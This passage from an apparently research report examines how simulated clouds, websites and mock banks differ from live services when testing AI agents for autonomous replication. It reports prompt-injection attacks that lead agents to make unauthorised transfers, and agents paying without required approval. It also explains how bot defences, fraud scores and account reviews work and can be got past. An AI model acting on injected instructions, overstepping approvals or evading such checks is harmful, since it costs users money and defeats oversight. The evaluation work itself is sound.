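A simulated service can be stricter than the real one on rate limits. Mazhar and colleagues found a small example in which one project's stress test succeeded on the live cloud but failed on LocalStack because the emulator had run out of network connections.

Some providers deliberately set lower rate limits in their sandboxes than in live use. Stripe, a payment company, allows an account 100 requests a second in live use and 25 in the sandbox, according to its developer guide *Rate limits*. A business that opens Stripe accounts for its own sellers can create 30 a second in live use and five in the sandbox. Banxa, which handles payments for cryptocurrency, allows 500 requests a minute in live use and 120 in its sandbox.

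An agent that sent Banxa a steady 200 requests a minute would have 40% of them refused in the sandbox and none in live use. If the refusals stopped it from finishing its task, the result would be a false fail. Banxa and Stripe both warn developers about this. Stripe discourages customers from using its sandbox to test how their systems handle heavy traffic, and recommends writing a mock with realistic delays instead. It says the sandbox imitates sending a charge to a payment gateway, so response times differ from live ones.

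A sandbox can also allow more requests than the live service. Banxa limits sandbox requests per merchant account, but live requests per IP address. Ten agents on one machine, each with its own merchant account, could together send 1,200 requests a minute in the sandbox but only 500 in live use. If a tester copied the live limit of 500 but applied it to each account, the agents could send 5,000 requests a minute, ten times what the live service allows.

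Testers can easily correct for these differences in rate limits because they know both figures. They can slow the agent down or ignore failures caused only by the sandbox's limit. A sandbox's approval of a test card is much harder to correct for, because the provider never made a real decision about the card.

### Agents with faulty tools

Researchers can use fault injection instead of copying one provider exactly. They add errors to an agent's tools and see how well it copes. Several groups tried this with AI agents in 2026, and their results vary widely.

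*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) gave agents simulated tools for scheduling, travel booking, customer support and online shopping. In some runs, 15% to 20% of tool calls failed because of timeouts, rate limits or incomplete replies. A simple agent that alternates between reasoning and acting recovered from 38 of 47 faults (81%), and its success rate fell by 7.5% compared with runs without faults. A more elaborate agent that also reflects on its mistakes recovered from 35 of 52 (67%), and its success rate fell by 10%.

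Gupta reports that rate limits did more damage than the other faults, lowering success by 2.5% compared with a mixture of faults. But each of the four conditions in this part of the experiment had 80 runs, so 2.5% is a difference of two runs, which could easily be chance.

In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) found much greater damage. They studied tools that agents reach through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to outside software. To make the faults realistic, they collected 57,240 discussions from the public code pages of 1,774 such tools and had a language model classify the reported failures. They then placed a program between the agent and its tools to produce faults in the same proportions. About 71% were plain error messages. Others were wrong answers that looked normal, long delays, or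 no reply.

The group made 1,350 runs with two models, three agent designs and 25 tasks. Another language model graded the results. With the faults switched on, the average score for completing the task fell 60%, from 8.08 out of 10 to 3.23. The agents still finished at least 88% of their runs in every combination of model and design. They mostly kept going and produced poor work, so a test that counted finished runs would have missed most of the decline.

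The model with about 120 billion parameters kept no more of its score than the one with 20 billion. It also finished slightly fewer runs, 91.1% against 95.6%, though that gap could be chance. The design of the software around the model seemed to matter more than the model's size. Both models were open and ran on ordinary Apple computers. Gupta used Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, which are also old by late 2026. Current agents would probably do better in both experiments, but neither gives a way to estimate how much better.

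The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the faults lasted for different lengths of time. Many of Gupta's faults were temporary, so the agent could succeed by retrying. In the other experiment, 91% of the faults were permanent, so a tool that failed once kept failing. Iannillo and colleagues describe this as a stress test, since people are more likely to report a fault that keeps coming back than one that disappears after a minute.

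Researchers have not settled on which errors to include. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), 20% of the injected faults are rate limits and 30% are timeouts. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) uses seven types of fault, none of them rate limits. It sets the chance of a fault at each step, between 0 and 50%, so longer tasks are more likely to hit one. At 10% a step, a ten-step task has a 65% chance of at least one fault (1 − 0.9^10).

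An agent at a live cloud provider would meet both temporary and permanent refusals. A rate limit clears within seconds and a container deletion eventually finishes, but a missing permission blocks the agent until someone grants it. Gupta's list of faults includes account suspension, as a severe form of rate limit that the agent cannot get past by retrying. A simulated cloud that returned only temporary errors would reward persistence without testing whether the agent could recognise a permanent refusal.

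## Website copies, live sites and changing interfaces

Cloud emulators answer requests from programs, but people usually open a cloud or bank account on a web page. To test that step safely, researchers need a copy of the website, which they usually run on their own machines and fill with fixed data. The agent sees each page as a screenshot, a text outline of the buttons and boxes, or both, and responds by clicking and typing.

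Most published comparisons between copied and live websites use everyday tasks such as shopping or looking things up. They show how well agents handle real web pages, but only occasionally how the companies that run those pages treat the agents.

### The same models on copied and real sites

Miyai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) made one of the few direct comparisons of copied and real websites in *WebChoreArena*. They wrote 532 tedious tasks for four copied sites: an online shop, the shop's administration pages, a discussion forum and a code-sharing site. One task is to find the highest-rated home audio product within a price range, which means checking many pages. They wrote another 70 for real websites and ran three models on both sets.

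| Model | Copied sites (532 tasks) | Real sites (70 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.3% | 31.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.8% | 24.3% |
| GPT-4o | 3.4% | 5.7% |

The two stronger models each scored about a third lower on the real sites than on the copies, and chance alone would rarely produce drops that large. GPT-4o scored higher on the real sites, but it solved only four of the 70 tasks there (5.7%), compared with the two or three expected from its rate on the copies.

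The gap suggests that copying a site affects scores, but it does not measure the effect, because the two sets of tasks were not matched. The real-site chores may have been harder. Miyai and colleagues also found that many real sites blocked their agents and that changing content made answers hard to check. They do not say how much of the drop came from blocking.

They emphasise that the models finished in the same order on both sets, but GPT-5's lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro on the real sites, 22 tasks to 17, could easily be chance. A stable ranking is also more useful for choosing between models than for judging whether any of them could open an account, which depends on how high the scores are.

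The copied sites came from WebArena, an older benchmark with faults of its own. Miyai and colleagues reviewed 229 WebArena tasks that three agents had all failed. In about 134 of them, the instructions or official answer were faulty, or the marking rejected reasonable answers. Some of those failures were wrongly recorded, for reasons unrelated to how closely the pages resembled real ones.

All three models in the table date from 2024 or 2025, and current agents almost certainly score higher on both kinds of site. It is harder to guess whether the gap between the two kinds has narrowed. A better model can make sense of a more cluttered page, but a site that blocks automated visitors may still block it.

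### What copies leave out

Copied sites are usually tidier than real ones. Yuan, Yin and colleagues (2026) tried to fix this in *WebForge*, which uses a series of AI agents to build whole websites for testing. One agent plans a task and the site it needs. Another builds the pages, using images and text from real sites. A third repairs faults and adds pop-up advertisements, cookie consent prompts and network delays. The last works through the solution in a browser and rejects tasks it cannot complete. Of 1,260 generated tasks, 934 remained.

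The noise makes the pages look more like the real web, but its effect on agents is unclear. Yuan and colleagues compared how many tasks were solvable with and without the repair-and-noise stage, which doesn't measure how much a pop-up lowers an agent's score.

Their evidence that scores carry over to real sites is also thin. They did not formally study the correlation and rely mainly on similar rankings elsewhere. Gemini 3 Pro beat Claude Sonnet 4.5, which beat GPT-5.2. On an independent set of 100 hard browsing tasks, the first two finished in the same order, with GPT-5 behind them. Three models can finish in only six orders, so one match does not prove much.

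A more serious limit for sign-up tests is that these sites are static files with no server behind them. Yuan and colleagues can imitate a login or a checkout by storing information in the agent's own browser, but there is no company to refuse the application or close the account a week later. Shopping and booking tasks, probably the closest to opening an account, still had the joint lowest average score of the seven subject areas, at 48.3%. A mistake early in a checkout can make all the later steps fail.

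Some actions hardly appear in web tests. In *Back to Basics*, Pham-Dinh, Ishmam and colleagues (2026) had a model label the interactions in 15,700 tasks from four older benchmarks, two of them based on real websites. Only 0.3% of the labels were for dragging something across the page, and none were for uploading a file. An agent that can't upload a file would probably fail many identity checks because it couldn't submit a document, and these benchmarks would not have revealed the problem.

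The group built 65 small websites to cover the missing actions and tested ten open models on them. The models completed only 12.4% of the dragging steps. Longer tasks were harder in a regular way. If p is the average success rate on tasks with one interaction, then

success rate on a task with n interactions ≈ p^n

With a success rate (p) of 62% on a single interaction, the formula predicts about 24% for three interactions and 9% for five. The measured averages stayed within 3.8 percentage points of the formula's predictions at every length. This supports the overstatement argument that success on separate steps is a poor guide to success on a whole process. However, the models were small, and current frontier agents would have a much higher p.

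### Practice on copies

Researchers can also test how much copies have in common with real sites by training an agent on the copies and trying it on live sites. Pham-Dinh and colleagues did this with a small model of about four billion parameters. They trained it on 3,128 short exercises from their own sites, nearly all of which involved a single interaction, and ran it on two sets of live-site tasks, WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web.

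| Version of the agent | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 45.5% | 17.9% |
| Trained on the copies | 32.8% | 8.6% |
| Untrained, with a planner | 59.9% | 21.8% |
| Trained on the copies, with a planner | 65.5% | 33.9% |

Training alone made the agent worse on live sites, because it had learned from the exercises to stop after one interaction. The planner, an untrained copy of the same model, solved this problem by dividing each task into small steps. With the planner, training helped on both sets, and the agent's skill with individual buttons and menus carried over to live sites.

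An agent trained in a simulation can also score well but develop different habits from one trained on the live service. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) compared training on a simulated search engine with training on a live one, and reports scores of 50.3% and 45.6%, respectively. The simulated engine was designed to leave details out of its search results, so agents trained on it learned to open more full pages, going from 2.5 to 4.0 per run. Agents trained on the live engine found enough in the search results, and the number of pages they opened fell to 1.5 per run.

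### When a live site blocks the agent

A live site may show the agent a CAPTCHA or deny it access, and testers then have to decide whether the agent has failed. *Emergence WebVoyager* (Akkil, Allaham and colleagues, 2026) compares 11 published evaluations that used WebVoyager, a benchmark of 643 tasks on 15 live sites. Three counted a CAPTCHA or similar block as the agent's failure, and the other eight did not report how they scored such blocks.

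Six of the evaluations also removed tasks as impossible, invalid or out of date. One removed three tasks, another removed 55, and three didn't report how many they removed. Akkil and colleagues considered many of the 55 merely difficult. The published success rates range from 44% to 90.5%, and it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the agents.

These choices can change a score a great deal. *WebFovea* (2026) sorts 100 live-site tasks by the best result across all of its agent's runs. The agent answered about 55 correctly. Sixteen sites were unreachable from the testers' network, and for 13 tasks the official answer was out of date or used a different definition. The same results support three quite different scores:

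| Tasks counted | Score |
|---|---|
| All 100 | 55% |
| All except the 16 on unreachable sites | about 65% |
| Also leaving out the 13 with doubtful answers | about 77% |

The last two figures are approximate because some tasks belong to more than one group. A site can also be unreachable for reasons other than a deliberate block.

Akkil and colleagues propose a common rule under which a person may solve a CAPTCHA for the agent on a site the task requires. Testers may repeat a run that failed for an outside reason, such as a rate limit or an outage, but not one that failed because the agent made a mistake. Under this rule, Operator, a browsing agent OpenAI released in 2025, scored 68.6%, below the 87% OpenAI had reported. Its scores ranged from 35% on Booking.com to 100% on Apple's site.

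Blocking probably explains little of that fall, because the rule excludes most blocks from the score. Akkil and colleagues had also replaced easy tasks with harder ones and required the agent to use a named website, whereas the original tasks let it look elsewhere.

Leaving blocks out makes sense for someone who wants to know how well an agent can use a website. Akkil and colleagues add that it is unrealistic and ethically problematic to expect agents to get past CAPTCHAs on their own. A test of autonomous replication asks something else. An agent working without human help has nobody to solve the CAPTCHA, so a block is part of the result. Testers could serve both purposes by publishing two numbers:

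success on the live site = share of tasks the agent can attempt × success on those tasks

Pham-Dinh and colleagues excluded WebVoyager tasks that were impossible or unreachable from their network, reducing the set from 643 to 536. Their best agent scored 65.5% on the remaining tasks. Counting the 107 excluded tasks as failures would lower its score to about 55%. That is a lower limit, because it counts impossible tasks against the agent.

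Banks' own websites are harder to study. In *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations*, Chowdhury, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran agents 145 times on ten live sites belonging to major UK banks and fashion retailers. The tasks, such as researching credit cards, needed no account, but anti-bot measures on several websites still kept agents out. Chowdhury and colleagues concluded that testing pages behind a login would require the company's cooperation, including a test account. Comparing a simulated bank sign-up with a real one would probably require similar help.

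### How quickly copies and tasks go out of date

Interface drift affects tests on live sites as well as copies, because a change to the site can make a task impossible. Yuan and colleagues cite two measurements for Mind2Web, a collection of 2,350 tasks from 137 real websites published in 2023. In one, 12% of the sampled tasks expired within a year. In the other, from 2025, nearly half of the original tasks were out of date within two years. A steady loss of 12% a year would remove only 23% in two years (1 − 0.88²), so either the pace increased or the two measurements used different samples or standards.

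Some tasks expire because they contain fixed dates. Akkil and colleagues found such dates in more than 75 of WebVoyager's 643 tasks, including a hotel search for January 2024. They now calculate the dates when the test starts. This also keeps the difficulty steady, because an agent may have to click through a calendar month by month to reach a distant date.

Changes to live websites over a few weeks seem to matter less for comparing agents. *EverydayBench* (2026) describes 77 tasks on live websites. A judging program checks each agent's claims against the current version of the pages the agent cites. The testers saved the agents' work and judged it again after 20 and 30 days, so any change in the scores came from the web. The comparisons between agents stayed largely the same.

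Testers can reduce the problem by not depending on one website. The tasks in *Mind2Web 2* (2025) mostly require information that an agent can find in several places. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) takes a similar approach and adds regular manual checks, with an archive of each old version so that earlier scores can still be interpreted. Avoiding dependence on one website isn't possible when the test is whether an agent can complete one provider's sign-up form.

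The method in *PersonaTrail* (2026) suits that case better because it distinguishes a changed interface from an impossible task. *PersonaTrail* replays recorded runs on the live website. If fewer than three succeed, it treats the site as changed and gives a capable model a fully specified version of the task. If the model succeeds, the task is still possible and only the old route no longer works. If the model fails, *PersonaTrail* tries to save the task by choosing a new target, such as another product.

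Copies can also break without any change to the original. Miyai and colleagues left WebArena's map site out of their benchmark partly because the site's place searches had stopped returning results in April 2025.

Programming interfaces usually change in a more orderly way than web pages. A provider typically numbers or dates each version and keeps the old one working for some time after releasing a new one, so that customers' software does not suddenly fail. An emulator of one version can therefore match the real interface's form for years.

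*DynamicMCPBench* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) measured how much live tools change when agents reach them through the Model Context Protocol. It repeated 246 recorded runs on the live tools. Of the 938 calls that completed, about 67% worked but returned a different result from before, and 33% returned the same result. Only 0.4% had clearly broken because a format had changed or stored data had disappeared. Another 320 calls failed for unknown reasons. If all of those failures were permanent, 26% of all calls would be broken.

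For these tools, answers changed far more often than interfaces clearly broke. The share of identical results ranged from 90% for software development tools to 19–25% for scholarly and government sources that rank search results. This suggests that a simulated cloud provider's interface may stay accurate much longer than its behaviour. A real provider can lower a default quota or start refusing more applicants without changing its interface version, and an old emulator would still follow the old rules.

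### Changes that hurt agents and changes that help them

Drift can cause false passes when an agent has learned one layout too well. *TimeWarp* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) includes an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each in six versions, most modelled on designs from different periods of the web. The tasks and data stayed the same, so any change in the scores came from the design. A small language model trained on the oldest version scored 23.0% on that version and 9.7% on a modern one. Without that training, it scored 18.8% on the modern version, so training on the old layout roughly halved its score there.

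Training on five of the versions instead raised the model's score on the unseen sixth from 23.0% to 29.7%. An agent trained on a single frozen sign-up page is therefore more likely to produce a false pass than one trained on many.

Newer designs were sometimes easier. One model that worked from screenshots scored 2.6% on the oldest version, and 21.4% on the fourth, which had a more orderly layout than the old pages, some of which had the search box at the bottom. The score fell to 14.2% on the fifth version, where icons had replaced some text and pop-up advertisements got in the way. People scored about 97% on every version. Ishmam and Marino tested only small open models, and frontier agents' scores probably drop less when a page changes.

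A live service can also become easier for agents to use than an old copy of its website if the provider adds an interface for them. For example, the Model Context Protocol lets an agent call a database or developer platform directly, without finding the right button on a page. An agent could then fail on the copy but succeed on the live service.

It is not clear how common this would be. Kamiński and colleagues tested 24 models on 750 tasks with these tools, and the best model succeeded on all three attempts for 51% of the tasks. Across all the models, the success rate was 39% on tasks that needed one or two tools and 13% on tasks that needed five or more. With these interfaces, the agent doesn't have to read pages, but it still has to choose the right tools and use them in the right order. The interfaces would also help more with renting a server than with signing up, because a provider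 usually requires an approved account before anyone can use them.

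## Fraud scoring, account review and suspension

Large cloud providers publish little about how they judge new applicants. Payment firms and sellers of bot defences publish more, because their customers have to install and adjust the products.

Suppose an agent applies for a server at a small, imaginary hosting company that uses real products for its checks, with a bot defence on the sign-up page and Stripe for card payments. The agent encounters the bot defence when it opens the page and gets a risk score when it pays. Staff may then review the payment, and monitoring continues while the account is open.

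### Bot defences without a puzzle

Many websites no longer rely on showing visitors a CAPTCHA. Their bot defences collect information in the background about the browser, the session and the visitor's behaviour, and use it to determine whether the visitor can continue.

Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues (2026), in *Broken Gates*, checked the landing pages of 350,174 popular websites for four widely used bot defences and found at least one on 35,786 sites. Of these, 67% used reCAPTCHA v3, a Google product that shows no puzzle and gives each session a score between 0 and 1, with a default threshold of 0.5 for accepting a visitor. The true number of protected sites is probably higher, because companies usually put these products on sign-up and login pages, which the study did not check.

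In the group's tests, paid CAPTCHA-solving services got past the puzzle-based defences 100% of the time but averaged only 23% against reCAPTCHA v3. When the group tested eight browser agents, results with Google's products depended more on the history of the account and browser than on the agent's skill. Results with Turnstile, a similar product from Cloudflare, depended on different features of the visit.

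A website could accept an agent in one run and refuse the same agent in the next, which makes a failure on a live page harder to interpret. Testers often start each run in a fresh browser so that earlier runs do not affect later ones. Because a fresh browser has no history, live tests can also produce false fails, in which an agent fails for that reason alone even though a human helper could have supplied what was missing.

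Ousat and colleagues are pessimistic about the defences themselves. They argue that attackers can obtain the signals these products trust, because ordinary people have to be able to produce them. This supports the weak-barrier view for this one step.

Testers can't simulate this kind of score by recording a real one, because the provider calculates it for a single session from what it observes during the visit and what it already knows about the visitor. If a tester opens the page, gets a score of 0.9 and replays it to an agent, the test doesn't show how the provider would have scored the agent.

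Testers can instead install the live product on their own page, as Ousat and colleagues did. This takes time, because products that judge visitors partly by past traffic may not work properly on a new page. The group kept its test pages public for more than eight months, with regular harmless visits, before the final tests.

Simulated sign-up pages usually have no bot defence, or one whose result is fixed in advance. Cloudflare's *Testing* lists dummy keys for developers building pages with Turnstile. Some keys always let the visitor pass, some always block, and one always forces a challenge. The live service rejects the tokens that dummy keys produce.

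Developers need these dummy keys because Turnstile detects automated testing programs as bots. Cloudflare warns that the live product would block such programs and make their results unpredictable. The dummy keys prevent this, which helps someone checking whether a form works but removes the behaviour that someone testing autonomous replication would most like to observe.

### The risk score on a payment

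The agent now enters a card number. Stripe's *Fraud scores explained* outlines what typically happens next, often within milliseconds:

1. The system gathers data about the payment, the customer, the device and the circumstances.
2. It compares each signal with patterns from past payments, both honest and fraudulent.
3. It gives more weight to strong warning signs, such as a location that doesn't match, than to small irregularities.
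4. A model combines the weighted signals into a single score.

Stripe's own system, Radar, considers hundreds of factors and uses data from millions of businesses, according to Stripe's *Risk insights*. A tester would not have that data. An email address that looks ordinary to one shop may have a bad record at others, which only a firm that serves all of them can see.

Radar's scores run from 0 to 99. Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention* gives the default thresholds, and the last column of this table shows how a tester gets the same outcome in Stripe's provider sandbox:

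| Live score | Risk level | Default outcome | In the sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–64 | Normal | The payment goes ahead | The tester uses an ordinary test card |
| 65–74 | Elevated | The payment goes ahead, and the business may review it | The tester uses the "elevated risk" test card |
| 75–99 | High | Stripe blocks the payment | The tester uses a "highest risk" test card |

In Stripe's sandbox, the card number determines the risk level, and the fraud model doesn't have to assess the applicant. Stripe's *Testing* tells developers to enter any value they like in most other fields, so an applicant with an absurd name gets the same result as one with a plausible name.

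The effect on a test score is easy to see:

success on the live service = share of forms completed correctly × share of those applicants the provider accepts

Suppose an agent completes the form correctly 90% of the time, and the live provider would accept 30% of those correct applications. The agent's live success rate would be 27%. In the sandbox, it would score 90% with the ordinary card and 0% with the blocked one. The 30% is invented, and the sandbox cannot measure the real acceptance rate because the tester sets it to 100% or 0% by choosing the card.

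The sandbox is more useful for studying what an agent does after a refusal. According to Stripe's *Testing use cases*, a payment blocked by Radar returns the same response as any other failed charge. The business can look up the reason in its records, but an applicant at the hosting company might learn only that the payment failed. A tester can reproduce this accurately and see whether the agent suspects a fraud check or assumes the card has insufficient funds.

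### Why the acceptance rate is hard to measure

A tester would need Stripe's cooperation to find the missing figure by letting agents make real payments, because the company's services agreement prohibits testing in live mode with real payment details.

Past payments are another possible source, and Stripe uses them to test fraud rules. Before a business adds a rule, Stripe finds the business's past live payments that the rule would have matched and shows how many succeeded, failed, or ended in a refund or dispute. A hosting company could run a similar search for a research group, but its past customers would be mostly people, whose acceptance rate could be very different from that of an agent with a new email address and no purchase history.

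Records of past payments also don't show whether a blocked payment would have turned out to be fraudulent, and even Stripe can't find out. Stripe warns businesses about this when they consider a rule that would allow payments it previously blocked. Stripe also deliberately changes the score it reports for a small share of payments to measure how well its models perform, so an imitation of Radar trained on recorded scores would learn partly from altered ones.

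Acceptance rates also vary between businesses that use Stripe. Stripe's *Risk factors recommendations* explains that Radar calculates some risk factors automatically, but many depend on the data the business sends. Businesses can also add their own rules. Two hosting companies that use Stripe could treat the same applicant differently, so a faithful simulation of one might be wrong about the other.

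### Transfers in mock banks

Several research groups have built mock banks for testing agents, and most of these banks carry out any transfer the agent requests.

The bank in *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a good example because other researchers often reuse it. The paper tests whether agents fall for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. The agent works for a bank customer and has 16 ordinary tasks, such as paying a bill described in a file. In the attacked versions, the attacker plants text in the bank's data instructing the agent to do something else. One of the attacker's nine goals is to have the agent send as much money as possible to the attacker's account.

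The bank has 11 tools. Six read information, such as the balance or recent payments. The other five send a payment, schedule one, change a scheduled one, change the password, or change the customer's details. Debenedetti and colleagues describe no screening of transfers, and none of the tools places a payment on hold or refers it to anyone. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which connects a different agent system to the same bank, treats sending money as a simple change to the bank's stored data, using a recipient, an amount, a subject and a date.

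A transfer that a real bank would find suspicious therefore goes through. In a run described in *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026), a user asks how much a New Year's gift cost. A small Llama model reads the list of payments, finds a planted instruction to send money to an unknown account, and follows it.

Li and Zhu (2026), in *Auditing Self-Evolution in Financial Agents*, ran 405 attacked tasks in AgentDojo's bank with Qwen 3.7 Flash, a recent Chinese model. In 58% of them, the agent made at least one change to the account that the user had not authorised, such as a transfer or a new password. Li and Zhu found these changes afterwards by comparing the bank's final data with what a correct run would have left.

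They also audited the programs that check whether the agent completed each of the 16 tasks, and found four faulty. One ignored the recipient, so an agent that sent the right amount to the wrong person passed. Another passed every run. Tests with a simulated bank can therefore produce false passes through faulty marking as well as through the bank's lenient decisions, and the marking is much easier to fix.

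AgentDojo has a good reason to leave out screening. It tests the agent's judgement, and a bank that stopped suspicious payments would make a gullible agent look safe. *The Harness Is the Model* (Huyut, 2026) deliberately makes the same choice. In its simulated bank, the agent is the bank's assistant and must follow rules adapted from EU law. Each case includes ready-made screening results for the recipients, which the agent is supposed to act on. If it sends money to a flagged recipient, the transfer succeeds and the scoring program records a violation.

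*Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) tested four recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, on tasks at two simulated banks. Some payments need approval through a queue, but the simulated bank carries them out even without approval. On the nine tasks Rupawalla checked for this, the agent paid without approval or paid the wrong amount in 41 of the 255 attempts that made a payment (16%). In one, it transferred $51,800 when only $43,650 was approved. All 41 attempts scored zero.

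In these simulated banks, scoring identifies transfers that a live bank's controls might block, but only after the run, when the agent can no longer react. Anyone using one of these banks to test autonomous replication would need to make it refuse some transfers during the run. Otherwise, every transfer would count as money successfully moved.

Some mock banks set conditions for certain actions. *SOPBench* (2025) requires a user to be logged in and have enough money for a bill payment, and to have a minimum credit score for a credit card. These conditions can catch an agent that skips a step or overspends, but not one that behaves suspiciously within the rules.

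The bank in *HARP* (2026) returns a risk score with transfers. In one run, an agent is told to transfer $3,875 to one account but enters a different one. The bank reports that the transfer succeeded and gives it a risk score of 35. This single transfer can't show whether a higher score would have stopped the payment. If no score ever stops a payment, the scores improve the bank's interface fidelity but not its behavioural fidelity.

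### Simulated reviewers

Some decisions go to a person. At the imaginary hosting company, staff might review payments with elevated scores, if the company's Stripe plan includes a review queue. The reviewer could ask the applicant what the server is for, or notice that several recent applications look alike. A tester could hire people to play the reviewer, but using a language model is cheaper.

*FraudBench* (Pai and Xian, 2026) gives some idea of how strict such a reviewer would be. The agent under test is the customer service assistant at a simulated bank, and a second model plays a caller attempting fraud. The assistant has to find and apply the relevant rule from the bank's 698 internal policy documents, which include rules on withdrawal limits, locked cards and a 48-hour delay after certain changes.

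Four agents each faced 107 scripted frauds once and handled between 49% and 65% of them safely. A failure wouldn't necessarily have lost a bank money, because an agent could also fail by giving the wrong reason when it referred a case to a colleague or by leaving an action out of the records. But an agent this unreliable would probably let through applications that an experienced fraud team would stop.

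FraudBench also shows why a simulated reviewer needs a record of past conduct. In some of its cases, a caller fails a check or says something incriminating, then makes a request that would be acceptable from anyone else, so the right answer depends on what happened earlier. RepliBench starts each task from scratch, so a reviewer added to one task would have no record of the agent's conduct in the others.

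A second problem is that a reviewer may make the same mistakes as the agent when both are the same model. In one version of Huyut's experiment, a copy of the model checked every action and message before it took effect. Rule violations fell from 9.6% of cases to 6.4%, and wrongful refusals did not increase. But the reviewer did not help with a rule that lets customers withdraw from a credit agreement within 14 days. The agents got 66.7% of those cases right with or without the reviewer, plausibly because it miscounted the days in the same way they did.

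The same could happen in a test of autonomous replication. If an agent's application contains an implausible detail, a copy of the agent reviewing it may find the detail plausible. Huyut's experiment used mid-sized open models with reasoning switched off, so stronger models would probably count days better, but they could still share other blind spots with their copies. Using a model from a different developer as the reviewer would reduce this risk.

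### Monitoring after approval

Scrutiny continues after approval. Stripe's *Protect yourself from card testing* describes its response to a common fraud in which criminals make small payments with stolen card details to find out which cards still work. Stripe uses rate limits, AI models, CAPTCHAs and continuing reviews. When it detects an attack, it chooses among these measures as the attack develops and tries not to disturb honest customers.

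A mock with fixed responses cannot imitate a live service whose behaviour depends on what all its recent visitors have done. An agent might open a page freely in the morning but have to solve a CAPTCHA there in the afternoon because someone else committed fraud. Testers could write a mock that becomes stricter after suspicious activity, but they would have to guess what counts as suspicious and how much stricter to make it.

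A business's early payments can also affect how later ones are treated. If a business refunds a payment and marks it as fraudulent, Stripe adds the card and the email address to that business's block lists. If many of a business's payments are declined, card issuers may treat its honest payments as riskier too, even after the fraud has stopped. An agent that tried to earn money by running its own business could therefore have a lower income for some time after a bad first week.

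Radar's fraud models score only the first payment of a recurring subscription, although the business's rules apply to every payment. A simulation that checked each monthly server bill as thoroughly as the first would be stricter than the live service in this respect and could produce false fails.

A business can also lose the money from a sale after the payment has succeeded. If a cardholder disputes a charge, Stripe takes the amount back from the business's balance and adds a fee. Suppose an agent makes ten $50 sales on the day of a test, and the test records $500 of income. If four customers later dispute their charges and win, the agent keeps $300 minus four dispute fees.

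Stripe's sandbox can simulate disputes and payouts (transfers of a business's earnings to its bank account). The tester decides whether a payout succeeds or fails. The tester can see how an agent copes with losing the money, but not how often the agent's customers would complain.

### Refusals that arrive after the test

Some of these decisions take far longer than others. The table includes AWS and Google Cloud, whose rules for new accounts affect an agent that applies to a large provider instead of the small hosting company.

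| Decision | When the customer feels it |
|---|---|
| Bot defence | During the visit |
| Risk score on a payment | At once |
| AWS account activation | Usually within minutes, but up to 24 hours |
| AWS quota for graphics processors | From the start, because the default is zero, until AWS raises it |
| Google Cloud's request for identity documents | At any time after suspicious activity, with possible suspension if the owner doesn't reply in time |
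| Disputed payment | After the cardholder notices the charge |

A test that lasts a few hours can include the first two, the default quota and, in most cases, account activation. It is likely to miss a slow activation, a later request for documents or a disputed payment, even if it uses a live service. Account closures are easy to miss too, as a simple model shows. Suppose a provider closes a suspicious account with the same probability h on each day that it remains open. Then

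chance of closure within t days = 1 − (1 − h)^t

If h, the daily chance of closure, is 5%, an account has about a 79% chance of being closed within 30 days but only about a 1.3% chance within six hours. An agent that would almost certainly lose its account within a few months would therefore nearly always finish a six-hour test with the account still open. The 5% is an invented figure, and testers have no easy way to learn the real one.

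Repeating a short test helps less than one might expect. When an event has not happened during a period of observation, statisticians can still put a rough upper limit on its rate (with 95% confidence):

highest plausible rate ≈ 3 ÷ total time observed

Ten six-hour runs on a live service add up to 2.5 days. If the provider closes no accounts in that time, the highest plausible rate is about 1.2 closures per account per day, so the runs could not rule out a provider that closes a typical account after 20 hours. To rule out a rate above 5% a day, the testers would need to observe accounts for about 60 days in total, for example two accounts for 30 days each.

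This assumes that closure is equally likely at every moment. If the provider reviews new accounts on the third day, six-hour runs will miss that review no matter how many there are. The testers would have to keep at least some accounts open past the third day.

Instant approval in a simulation inflates measures of persistence in two ways, which matter over different lengths of time.

**The simulation leaves out the wait for account activation.** In a six-hour test, an agent whose simulated account opens immediately might have a server running for nearly all six hours. If activation at AWS took the full 24 hours, the agent would have no server during the test. In a 30-day test, the same wait would take up only about 3% of the agent's running time.

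The simulation never closes the agent's account, which hardly affects the result of a six-hour test but greatly affects that of a long one. If a real provider had a 5% chance of closing the account each day, and the agent couldn't get a replacement, it would keep its server for an average of about 15 days out of 30. In the simulation, it would keep the server for all 30.

The inflation probably mattered little to RepliBench's published results, because models did poorly at persistence anyway. It will matter more as agents improve.

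### Putting time into a simulation

Testers can simulate a month's delays without waiting a month. Stripe's sandbox can move its clock forward so that subscriptions renew and bills fall due. A simulated cloud provider could do the same, so that a test could cover a month of bills, account reviews and closures in an afternoon.

Some of the timing is easy to copy because providers publish it. A mock of AWS could leave the account inactive for 24 simulated hours and set the graphics processor quota to zero. The tester could then see whether the agent waits, writes to customer support, or wrongly reports that it has a working server. This would be a fair test of the agent's patience and its honesty about progress.

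Published figures don't cover outcomes that depend on someone's decision, such as whether AWS grants an agent's request for a higher quota. A tester who doesn't know how AWS would respond can run the test twice, with the mock granting requests in one run and refusing them in the other. If the agent fails even when the mock grants every request, that is useful evidence that it can't do the task. If it passes only when the mock grants the request, the outcome depends on AWS's decision.

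When a test moves the clock forward, the agent does less work than it would in a real month, and it may have no chance to misread a bill or let a payment card expire. In a long real test, the agent would face the risk of its own mistakes as well as the provider's reviews. A fast clock can therefore overstate persistence even if the simulated provider closes accounts at the right rate.

In many mock banks, time does not pass. Every case in Huyut's bank takes place on 26 October 2026. The agent has to work out how many days have passed since a customer signed an agreement, but nothing can happen on a later day. The bank can therefore test whether an agent follows the rules that day, but not whether it could keep an account open over time.

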